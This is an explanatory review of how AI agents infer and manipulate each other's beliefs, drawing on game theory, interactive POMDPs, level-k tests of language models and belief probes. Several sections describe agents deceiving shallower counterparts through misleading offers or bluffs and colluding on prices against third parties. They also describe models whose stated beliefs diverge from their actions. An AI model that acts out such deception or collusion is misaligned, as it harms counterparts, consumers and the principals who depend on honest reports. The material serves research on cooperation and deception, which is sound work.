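# How AI agents that model each other's reasoning manipulate beliefs, make agreements and collude

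## Background: games, beliefs and manipulation

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal, usually on someone else's behalf. When two agents meet, say to settle a price or divide up a job, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. An agent therefore does better if it can work out what its counterpart believes, wants and expects, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists this ability among those machines need to cooperate. But an agent that knows what its counterpart believes can also try to change those beliefs to its own advantage, and two agents that can predict each other can reach an arrangement that harms someone else.

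An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents can come into conflict even when each one does what its own principal wants, because the principals may want different things. Most of the vocabulary for describing how agents interact comes from game theory, the mathematical study of such situations.

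### The prisoner's dilemma

A game is a situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. A theorist describes a game by listing the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each player values each outcome. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions.

The best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, is named after a story about two prisoners. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells. Each cares far more about their own freedom than about the other. A prosecutor offers them both the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get light sentences.

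Call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and put numbers on the outcomes. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The most common payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma in the literature are 5, 3, 1 and 0, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*. If A expects B to cooperate, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If A expects B to defect, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in either case, and since the game is symmetric, so does B. Both therefore defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

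Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other defects lowers their own payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Each strategy in an equilibrium must be a best reply to the others, but the outcome need not be good for anyone. As Dafoe and colleagues observe, the definition therefore assumes that each player has in effect predicted the others correctly.

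Theory of mind doesn't help the prisoners, because A can know everything about B's thoughts and still do better by defecting. If the players expect to meet again, in a repeated game, a player can punish a defection in a later round. Let δ be the chance, after any round, that there will be another. Suppose B cooperates until A defects once and then defects forever. If A always cooperates, A's expected total is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). If A defects from the start, A gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). A does at least as well by cooperating whenever δ is 1/2 or more.

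Tit-for-tat is a gentler strategy than permanent punishment. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A can defect once for 5, cooperate in the next round for 0 and then return to mutual cooperation, so tit-for-tat deters defection only if δ is at least 2/3. It also handles errors badly. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (2011) notes that one mistaken or misread move can start a run of retaliation from which the pair never recovers.

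If both players know that the game will last exactly ten rounds, neither can lose any later cooperation by defecting in round ten, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can then change what happens in round ten, so they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* states that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known, and that cooperation becomes feasible when the players cannot tell how long the game will last.

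The backward argument works only if A knows the length of the game, knows that B knows it, knows that B knows that A knows it, and so on for about as many layers as there are rounds. Dafoe and colleagues point out that players who share fewer layers of knowledge may go on cooperating. Agents that reason more about each other can therefore both end up worse off.

Even when the game has no known end, mutual defection remains an equilibrium alongside the cooperative ones. If A is sure that B will always defect, A should always defect too. The equilibrium two players reach depends on what each expects of the other.

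### Beliefs and types

Here, an agent's belief is the probability it assigns to some state of affairs, and evidence changes that probability. Suppose a buyer's agent negotiating for a used van initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the gearbox is sound. Suppose also that sellers volunteer the service record for 90% of vans with sound gearboxes, but for only 30% of vans with failing ones. Out of 200 vans, sellers would offer the record for 90 of the 100 sound ones and 30 of the 100 failing ones. The chance that this gearbox is sound therefore rises to 90 out of 120, or 75%, if the seller offers the record, and falls to 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, if the seller doesn't. This way of revising a probability is called Bayes's rule.

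In the example, the buyer's evidence is the seller's behaviour. A seller that understands how the buyer reasons can therefore manipulate the buyer's beliefs by choosing its behaviour to influence that 75%.

In game theory, an agent's type is what other agents do not know about it, namely its goals, private information and beliefs. For bargaining, Hammond and colleagues mention how much the other side values a possible agreement, what it could get elsewhere, and what it believes about others. Including beliefs makes types awkward to handle, because A's type then includes what A thinks about B, which may include what B thinks about A. An agent's depth of mentalising is the number of these layers it can represent. When players do not know each other's types, theorists use the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a version of the Nash equilibrium that requires players' beliefs to fit the strategies the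 others are actually playing.

Private information can prevent a deal that both sides want. Hammond and colleagues retell the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars. The owner of a good car would like to tell the buyer that it is good, but the owner of a bad car would say the same thing. The buyer can't tell which car is good and may refuse both.

### Reinforcement learners and language-model agents

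Two kinds of AI agent appear in most of the experiments on these questions, and they adapt in different ways.

A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that have brought high rewards. A simple one keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it part of the way towards each new reward. If it values defection at 2, defects, and receives 5, then a learner that moves a tenth of the way raises its estimate to 2.3. It can do this without representing the other player at all. Dafoe and colleagues call this model-free learning and contrast it with model-based learning, in which the agent builds an explicit model of its surroundings and plans with it. They count both as ways of understanding others, since a strategy that has adapted to another player's habits contains a prediction of those habits, whether or not the agent represents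 it explicitly. Two model-free learners can arrive at cooperation by trial and error without either having an explicit representation of it.

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that developers train on a large amount of text and then train further to follow instructions. The agent receives its goal in words, reads incoming messages, and writes replies or commands to other software. During a negotiation, the model's parameters normally stay fixed, but the agent adapts because its input includes the whole exchange so far, so an offer in the third message can change its reply in the fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents derived from the same underlying model may find it easier to reason about one another, which has no close parallel among human negotiators.

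Because of this difference, another agent can influence a language-model agent mainly through what it adds to the conversation, and a reinforcement learner through the rewards the learner receives. Influencing what another agent learns, rather than what it currently believes, is called opponent shaping.

### Informing, persuading, deceiving and manipulating

Belief manipulation means acting or speaking to change another agent's beliefs so that it acts in the manipulator's favour. Honest talk often changes beliefs and benefits the speaker too, so the definition also has to depend on whether the resulting belief is true and who gains when the listener acts on it.

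In the van example, the seller's agent asks £7,000. The van is worth £9,000 to the buyer if the gearbox is sound and £6,000 if it is failing, and £5,000 to the seller in either case. The buyer's agent thinks the two conditions are equally likely, so buying now has an expected gain of £500. A mechanic can find out by tomorrow whether the gearbox is sound, for £200. If the buyer's agent waits, it will buy only if the gearbox is sound, for an expected gain of £1,000 less the fee, or £800. So it plans to wait. The seller's agent knows whether the gearbox is sound and can do any of the following.

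| | What the seller's agent does | Belief it causes | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Admits that the gearbox is failing | True | The buyer, who saves the mechanic's fee |
| Persuading | Sends a workshop's genuine report that the gearbox is sound | True | Both: the buyer saves the fee and the seller gets the money a day sooner |
| Deceiving | Sends a forged report that a failing gearbox is sound | False | The seller gains £2,000 and the buyer loses £1,000 |
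| Manipulating without deceiving | Keeps quiet about a failing gearbox and mentions, truthfully, that another buyer is coming at noon | True | The seller gains £2,000 and the buyer loses £1,000 |

In the last row, the buyer's agent is manipulated using only honest statements. If it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the rival will take the van, the expected gain from waiting for the mechanic falls below £500, and buying at once looks better. It buys and overpays by £1,000. Its mistake was to treat silence about the gearbox as no evidence. On the earlier figures, when a seller volunteers no service record, the buyer's belief should fall to 12.5%. At that level the van is worth £6,375, so the price of £7,000 is too high. An agent is harder to manipulate with true statements if it asks why the other side is not mentioning something.

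Other writers define manipulation differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that experts often define it by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, in contrast with rational persuasion, which uses honest argument and leaves people endorsing their new beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups philosophical accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. For instance, a definition based on covertness fits misdirection well but excludes nagging and guilt trips, which are hard for the target to miss. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will ever fully fit the word's use.

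Manipulation is even harder to define for AI systems. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) observes that many definitions rely on belief and intent, which are hard to apply to such systems. For example, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds broad agreement that a deceiver must intend to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) cites a definition of deception by Park and colleagues that doesn't mention intent and requires only that a system systematically induce false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Experimenters can check this second definition much more easily.

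*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also supports asking who gains, since it ties its leading case of AI manipulation to outcomes that favour the AI, its designers or a third party over the user. The two-question test is still a working convention, and it gives odd answers in some cases. It counts a surgeon as a persuader if she says "90% survive" instead of "10% die" to steer a patient towards an operation that really is best, though some philosophers would call that manipulation. A well-meant lie that benefits the listener fits none of the four rows. Neither case matters much when two agents bargain for rival principals, and a researcher who knows the facts and the payoffs can apply the test there without having to determine what goes on inside the agents.

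### Collusion

So far, only the two agents' principals could lose. Now suppose that the players are two petrol stations on the same road, and that "cooperate" in the payoff table means keeping the price high. If both do so, each earns 3. A station that undercuts its neighbour takes most of the customers and earns 5, and if both cut their prices, each earns 1. The stations face a prisoner's dilemma, but drivers are better off if the stations fail to cooperate.

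Hammond and colleagues find no universal definition of collusion, but say it generally means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. In explicit collusion, the parties communicate to agree on what they will do, as when the two owners settle the price by telephone. In tacit collusion, they coordinate without communicating an agreement. As in the repeated game, each owner holds the price because he expects the other to match any cut by the next morning.

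The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues note that it is hard to say that a simple trading algorithm intends anything, and that agents may communicate in forms quite unlike human speech. They add that two agents can act in a coordinated way without exchanging a message, because a common cause, such as shared training, has shaped both. The distinction is still useful because an investigator who looks for messages will find them only in explicit collusion.

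Collusion of any kind draws on the abilities that let two agents escape mutual defection. Each agent must predict what the other will do, expect the other to punish defection, and trust the other to return its restraint. These abilities do not depend on whether an agreement harms a third party, meaning anyone affected by it who took no part in making it. In a paper written to promote research on cooperation, Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperative skill can harm people outside the cooperating group, and give price-setting firms as one example. They also warn that an agent that learns to send messages others take as honest has learned something useful for deceiving them.

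They conjecture that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill will nonetheless do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while improvements in coercion on both sides tend to cancel out. Larger and more inclusive groups also seem to have done better over the long run than small parasitic ones. The argument depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. Drivers who buy petrol have no agent in the pricing game, so when the two stations' agents get better at predicting each other, the drivers have no matching improvement to offset it, and they bear the kind of harm that cartels are banned for causing.

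## How an agent infers what another agent believes and wants

Suppose a buyer's agent wants a second-hand camera that is worth 100 to its principal. It doesn't know the seller's reservation price, the lowest price the seller would accept, but it thinks 40, 60 and 80 are equally likely. It offers 50 and the seller refuses. A seller with a reservation price of 40 would have accepted, so the agent rules out 40 and gives 60 and 80 a probability of 50% each.

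The buyer is again using Bayes's rule, with the refusal as the evidence. It needs a list of the sellers it might be facing and a prediction of what each would do. Less certain predictions make the conclusion less certain. Suppose a seller whose price is 40 refuses an offer of 50 one time in ten, perhaps by mistake, while the other two possible sellers always refuse. A refusal then lowers the chance that the price is 40 from 33% to about 5%, rather than to zero.

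The buyer next offers 70. A seller whose lowest acceptable price is 60 gains 10 by accepting, and will do so if it considers only the current offer. But a seller that can predict what the buyer will infer from a refusal has a reason to refuse. The buyer will then think the seller's lowest price is 80 and may offer 85 to secure the deal, in which case the seller would gain 25. Refusing is better than accepting if the seller thinks the chance of getting that offer is above 40%.

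The buyer's inference goes wrong because it considers only sellers who don't think about the buyer. If it realises that a seller at 60 would refuse 70 just as a seller at 80 would, the refusal gives it no information, and it should keep treating 60 and 80 as equally likely. The same doubt applies to the earlier refusal of 50.

### Interactive POMDPs

The standard mathematical model of one agent acting under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent can't see the state of the world directly. It gives each possible state a probability, revises those probabilities after each action and observation, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. A POMDP represents other agents only as noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) proposed the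 interactive POMDP, in which the agent is also uncertain about the other agents.

In this framework, agent B's type consists of B's belief and B's "frame". The frame covers the actions open to B, what B can observe, how the world responds, and B's rewards, so it contains B's goals. Agent A's belief gives a probability to each combination of a state of the world and a type of B. Because B's type includes B's belief, A's belief is nested, meaning that it includes a belief about what B believes. A can also consider simpler models of B that contain no beliefs, such as one in which B picks each action with a fixed frequency.

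After each round, A updates its belief as follows.

1. For each type B might have, A works out what that type would have done.
2. A works out how that action, together with its own, would have changed the world, and what B would then have observed.
3. A revises the belief inside each type, as B would have revised it.
4. A raises the probability of the combinations that fit what A itself observed, and lowers the rest.

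When A knows the state of the world and sees B's action, the calculation for each type θ reduces to:

new probability of θ ∝ (probability that type θ takes the observed action) × (old probability of θ)

The sign ∝ means that A rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The camera buyer did this calculation. Nested beliefs take more work because θ changes between rounds as B learns.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the framework with a game in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. An agent gains 10 for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens for a growl. The growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl, opening the other door has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening again is better. After two growls from the same side, the agent can be 97% sure, and the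 expected payoff rises to 6.7. But whenever either agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again. An agent that has heard two growls therefore has to consider whether the other agent has heard enough to open a door, because opening one would make the growls out of date.

The framework also assumes that no agent can directly observe or alter another's beliefs. Agent A can change what agent B believes only by doing something that B observes and reasons about, which rules out what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call "mind control". The seller who refuses 70 manipulates the buyer within these rules, because the buyer sees the refusal and updates its own beliefs to its disadvantage.

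### Depth of mentalising and its limit

No computer can work through an infinite series of beliefs about beliefs, so practical models stop at a fixed depth. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) numbers the depths starting from −1.

| Depth | What the agent represents | Camera example |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | No other agent; the other's moves are part of the environment | A seller who accepts any offer at or above its reservation price |
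| 0 | The goals of a depth −1 agent | A buyer who infers the reservation price from refusals |
| 1 | The goals and beliefs of a depth 0 agent | A seller at 60 who refuses 70 so that the buyer will infer 80 |

A buyer who saw through the refusal would have depth 2. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's numbering, an agent that treats others as noise is at level 0, which corresponds to depth −1 here. Under either numbering, an agent can plan to change another's beliefs only if it represents those beliefs, which starts at depth 1 in the table.

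An agent of finite depth cannot correctly model a deeper one. The depth 0 buyer's list contains only depth −1 sellers, and Bayes's rule shifts probability among them without adding new ones. When a depth 1 seller refuses 70, the buyer becomes certain of 80, and further refusals will never bring it back to 60. The buyer could add depth 1 sellers to its list, but it would then be a depth 2 agent, and a depth 3 seller would still be missing. To cover every case, the buyer would need a model of a seller who models the buyer completely, so the model would have to contain itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the halting problem, the result that no program can determine for every program whether it will stop.

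The limit applies to inference, and a shallow agent can still do reasonably well. Alon and colleagues point out that it may notice behaviour that fits none of its hypotheses, even if it can't explain it. They also cite work by Yu and colleagues on agents that learn from experience how to respond well to a deeper opponent.

Deeper nested reasoning takes much more computation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that if an agent considers M models at each layer, planning at level l means solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per layer, that is about 1,000 at level three. Even one POMDP is hard to solve. No efficient general method is known for a fixed number of rounds, and no algorithm can solve every case when the number is unlimited. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a faster approximation, in which the agent predicts the other as if the other could see the state of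 the world perfectly. The time for nested reasoning then grows only in proportion to its depth. The approximation works best when the other agent has good sensors.

### Level-k reasoning

Economists use a simpler model, level-k reasoning, for games that people play once, with no earlier moves to learn from. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Level 1 corresponds to depth 0 in the table above.

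The usual test is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose at random, so their average is 50. Each higher level guesses two thirds of the previous level's number, so a level-1 player guesses 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone guesses 0.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people's first guesses in the original experiment clustered near 37, rather than 0. If the average is 37, the winning number is about 25, so a level-2 player beats both a level-3 player and a player who guesses 0. Reasoning deeply therefore helps a player only when the others do it too.

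In the cognitive hierarchy model, which *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) presents alongside level-k, each player expects the others to be a mix of lower levels. A level-2 player who thinks two fifths of the others are at level 0 and three fifths are at level 1 expects an average of 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7.

Language models tend to guess lower than people. Teo cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed around 18, too low to do well against a human crowd. Teo tested Qwen 2.5, an older model family, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one ten-round game, each token a player puts into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of four players, so the group gains and the contributor loses. People contribute less as the rounds go on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and the models didn't defect even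 when the prompt identified the final round. Teo concludes that each model keeps to a fixed level and doesn't revise its beliefs during play. The study is a working draft on one model family, and Teo cites a wider benchmark by Affonso in which models do defect at the end.

### How well language models infer another player's reasoning

The classic games are poor tests of language models, whose training data probably contains decades of published results on them. Some also fail to separate the levels. In one negotiation game, for example, a level-2 player makes the same proposal as a level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built four games in which each level, up to nine or ten, has its own correct move. In one, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. Asking for exactly 2 less than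 the other player earns a bonus of 24, and asking for exactly 1 less earns 8. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on, down to 50 at level 10. In another game, five players form a ring and successive levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model can't succeed by subtracting the same number each time.

The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In some trials the prompt described the opponent's level. In others the model received 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level. The table shows how often the models made exactly the right move, from the worst model to the best, when the records of past play were least noisy.

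| Game | Level described | Level inferred from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game (asking for 50 to 70) | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When the opponent's level was described to the models, Sonnet had the lowest score in every game. Its answers were still nearly always within one level of the right one, because beyond level 4 it made each step correctly but stopped one step early. Models did worst in the auction and the demand game when they had to infer the level, which is closer to what a negotiating agent has to do. Some errors came after a correct inference, as when the models identified a level-0 opponent and then reasoned several steps too far.

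Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether a model's written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. Every model was right more often in trials where it did. Across all trials, including those with noisier records, DeepSeek was right in 21.4% of trials with such reasoning and 10.4% of those without. This is a correlation, and such reasoning may be more common in easier trials. The figures don't support the researchers' claim that better models reason this way more often. Sonnet did so least, in 6% of trials, but its overall accuracy works out at about 21%, against 17% to 18% for the others.

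A model can also predict another player's moves correctly but fail to use the prediction. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, now an old model, play a ten-round game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People often settle this by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated, although it could predict the partner's moves. It did better when the prompt asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

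In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. For *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The agents had $10 to split and up to five rounds to agree. The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and prompted some to reason about their own beliefs and aims, some about the other player's, and some about both. They report that these prompts brought behaviour closer to human norms than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did, but say in a footnote that most effects of the reasoning method did not hold up when they allowed for dependence between simulations. They also set the human norms themselves, as ranges based on earlier research, so matching those norms doesn't show that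 an agent correctly inferred what the other player believed or wanted.

### Whether stated beliefs predict actions

A principal could monitor an agent by asking what it believes about the other side, but only if the agent acts on the belief it reports. When Zhang and Sarkar described the opponent's level of reasoning to a model, the belief in its written reasoning nearly always implied the same depth as its move.

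Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a much looser connection. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated two-choice games, a form of poker, and a word game with a hidden impostor. To find out what a model had inferred about, say, an opponent's card, they asked it and also trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads an estimate from the network's internal activity. The probe was more accurate than the stated answer in four of five comparisons. They attribute the exception to the different kind of probe they had to use there. They also trained an equally simple predictor on the raw record of the game, and its guesses about the opponent's type were near chance, which suggests that the network had done the inference itself. Acting optimally on the probe's estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games.

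Part of the disagreement may come from the prompts. In the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues asked models for only a single letter, while Zhang and Sarkar let models reason first where possible. However, when Sobotka and colleagues put the probe's belief estimates into the prompt, the models responded to them more strongly but did not consistently earn more.

Having the right belief seems to help. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports probes of a model's belief about its opponent. Against tit-for-tat, the model ended almost half of the rounds with the wrong belief, and it learned to return cooperation where its belief was right.

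Probes require access to the network, but the tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) need only a model's answers. The researchers ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about a case, the decision should not help predict the truth among cases with the same stated probability. Decisions should also shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. On medical diagnosis tasks, the models' decisions reflected information that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. The tasks had no opponent, so the results may not hold in a negotiation, where an agent might gain by misreporting its beliefs.

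### A model of other minds, or pattern matching?

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. In one, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child or model must say what that person thinks is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kosinski that used forty newly written stories, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman altered such stories to remove the false belief, as a transparent bag would, and in many cases GPT-3.5 solved the original but not the altered version. Akata and colleagues cite later work in which GPT-4 handled variants that GPT-3.5 had failed.

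*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) sets out two requirements from the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti for a valid test of theory of mind. The test must require the subject to distinguish another's mental state from its own knowledge, and it must rule out simpler explanations such as keyword matching.

There is evidence that models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which probes of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, recovered a character's belief separately from the true state of the story. The book cites results on other tasks as a sign that these representations affect behaviour. The effect looks weaker in strategic games, where a model's actions changed only a little when Sobotka and colleagues pushed its internal activity towards a particular belief.

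Pattern matching is harder to rule out. Zhang and Sarkar cite work by Nie and colleagues in which performance fell sharply when games with randomly generated payoffs replaced well-known ones, and work by Georgousis and colleagues in which models kept playing the familiar strategy after the payoffs had changed. Zhang and Sarkar's own games are unfamiliar, so remembered answers are unlikely to explain the high scores when the opponent was described. But a model can reach those scores by calculating one best reply after another, without inferring anything about a particular opponent. The trials with past moves do require such inference, and results there varied widely from game to game.

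*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) concludes that most authors are sceptical about theory of mind in language models. Part of the dispute is over what the term means. In their note to the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, the editors describe a "ravine" between scientific and engineering views of what counts as theory of mind.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) objects that most theory-of-mind tests make the model a spectator, who can predict what someone will do by association, without understanding how beliefs cause actions. A more demanding test would require the model to work out which belief to change to get another agent to act differently.

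## How an agent changes what another agent believes

To change another agent's beliefs, an agent has to supply evidence through its actions or messages and predict what the other agent will conclude from it. Alon and colleagues simulated a repeated ultimatum game in which one agent changed the beliefs of another that mentalised less deeply.

### Deceiving through actions

In each of 12 rounds, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If it refuses, both get nothing that round.

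The receiver has depth 0, so it tries to infer the sender's goals but doesn't consider that the sender may be thinking about the receiver's beliefs. It allows for three types of sender.

| Type | What the sender does | Receiver's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often, whatever the receiver does | Accept everything |
| Threshold 0.1 | Starts near 0, offers more after a refusal, and wants to keep at least 0.1 | Refuse until the offers stop rising |
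| Threshold 0.5 | Does the same, but wants to keep at least 0.5 | Refuse until the offers stop rising |

A receiver can bargain with a threshold sender by refusing its offers, but refusing a random sender's offers only wastes money. A greedy sender of depth 1 can work this out, so it tries to pass for a random sender by opening with a high offer.

Suppose the receiver starts by giving each type a probability of one third. A random sender makes any particular offer with probability 1/11, or about 0.091. Assume, for illustration, that each threshold sender would open this high with a probability of only 0.001. The one-third terms cancel, so after the first offer the receiver's probability that the sender is random is

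0.091 / (0.091 + 0.001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.98

The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver accepts them. The low offers are consistent with a random sender, which is as likely to offer 0.1 as 0.9, but not with a threshold sender, which repeats an offer once the receiver has accepted it. So however low the offers get, "random" remains the best explanation on the receiver's list. The receiver applies Bayes's rule correctly throughout but reaches the wrong conclusion because its list doesn't include the true explanation.

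The deceptive sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when its own threshold was 0.1, and 70% more when its threshold was 0.5. These figures compare what the sender kept with what the receiver mistakenly expected it to keep, not with what it would have earned by bargaining openly.

### From action to reward

Alon and colleagues break the process into steps. Call the manipulating agent A and its target B, and let B's policy be its rule for choosing actions. The later effect of A's action on A's own reward is then, roughly, a product:

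(effect of A's action on B's belief) × (effect of that belief on B's policy) × (effect of that policy on B's next action) × (effect of B's action on A's reward)

If any factor is zero, A gains nothing. For example, once the receiver is sure enough to accept every offer, making it surer doesn't help A. A also has to account for any immediate loss from its action. With the generous opening offer, A loses money in the first round and earns it back over the next eleven.

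The product doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. When A and B share a goal, the most beneficial way for A to change B's belief is often to reveal something B doesn't know. Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive only if it gives A at least as much reward as any other policy, leads B to consider some false type at least as likely as A's true one, and causes B to act in A's favour and against B's own interest.

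In their second game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A row player picks top or bottom while a column player picks left, middle or right. One of two payoff tables sets the row player's winnings for all 12 rounds. The column player never knows which table it is, and neither player sees its winnings until the end.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table 1, top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
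| **Table 1, bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Table 2, top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Table 2, bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A row player that knows which table applies and expects the column player to choose at random plays top under table 1 and bottom under table 2. A column player of depth 0 can therefore infer the table from the row player's choice and pick the column where it loses nothing. A row player of depth 1 exploits this inference by opening with bottom under table 1. The column player concludes that table 2 applies and picks left, and the row player wins 4.

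A column player of depth 2 recognises the bluff, answers bottom with right and wins 2 in each round. The row player can't explain this reply and attributes it to chance, because its list contains only column players that fall for the bluff. Extra depth lets an agent deceive a shallower opponent but doesn't protect it against a deeper one.

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023), Alon, Schulz, Rosenschein and Dayan studied a buyer that deceives a seller. The seller infers what the buyer wants from its actions and sets prices accordingly. A buyer that reasons deeply enough about the seller fakes interest in an item it doesn't want, so that the seller will charge less for the item the buyer does want.

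The researchers used mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, to measure how much the buyer conceals. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to want a lamp or a chair. If it always looks first at the item it wants, its first look gives the seller one bit of information, which is enough to identify that item. If it does so 75% of the time, the seller can be only 75% sure which item it wants, and the mutual information falls to about 0.19 bits. At 50%, it is zero.

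Sellers that reasoned more deeply responded by reinterpreting the buyer's signals or ignoring them. A seller that ignores a signal can't be deceived by it, but it also can't learn from it when the buyer is honest.

### Messages that cost nothing

Unlike looking at a lamp or making a generous offer, sending a message may have no consequences of its own. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody, and carry no direct penalty if they are false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that whether the listener should believe such messages depends on how far the two sides' interests differ. According to the summary of their result in *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019), in every equilibrium the sender divides the possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

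For example, an adviser knows how much computer storage a client needs, while the client thinks any amount from 0 to 100 terabytes is equally likely. The client wants to buy exactly what it needs, but the adviser earns commission and wants it to buy 10 terabytes more than it needs. If the client believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to the true one. If the client learned to subtract 10, the adviser would add 20, and so on, so no exact figure can be credible.

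A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the adviser says "small" when the need is below 30 and "large" when it is above. The client then buys the average need for that group, which is 15 for "small" and 65 for "large". If the client needs exactly 30, the adviser wants it to buy 40. Both 15 and 65 miss that by 25, so the adviser has no reason to prefer either message. If the client needs 20, the adviser wants it to buy 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the adviser does better by truthfully saying "small".

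The cut-off falls as the adviser's bias grows. For a bias of b terabytes, it is 50 − 2b, which reaches zero when b is 25. Beyond that, the only equilibrium is what economists call babbling, where the adviser's words have no connection with the facts and the client ignores them. Babbling is an equilibrium in every cheap-talk game, because the adviser gains nothing by choosing words carefully if the client ignores them. With a smaller bias, more informative equilibria also exist. A bias below about 8 allows three intervals.

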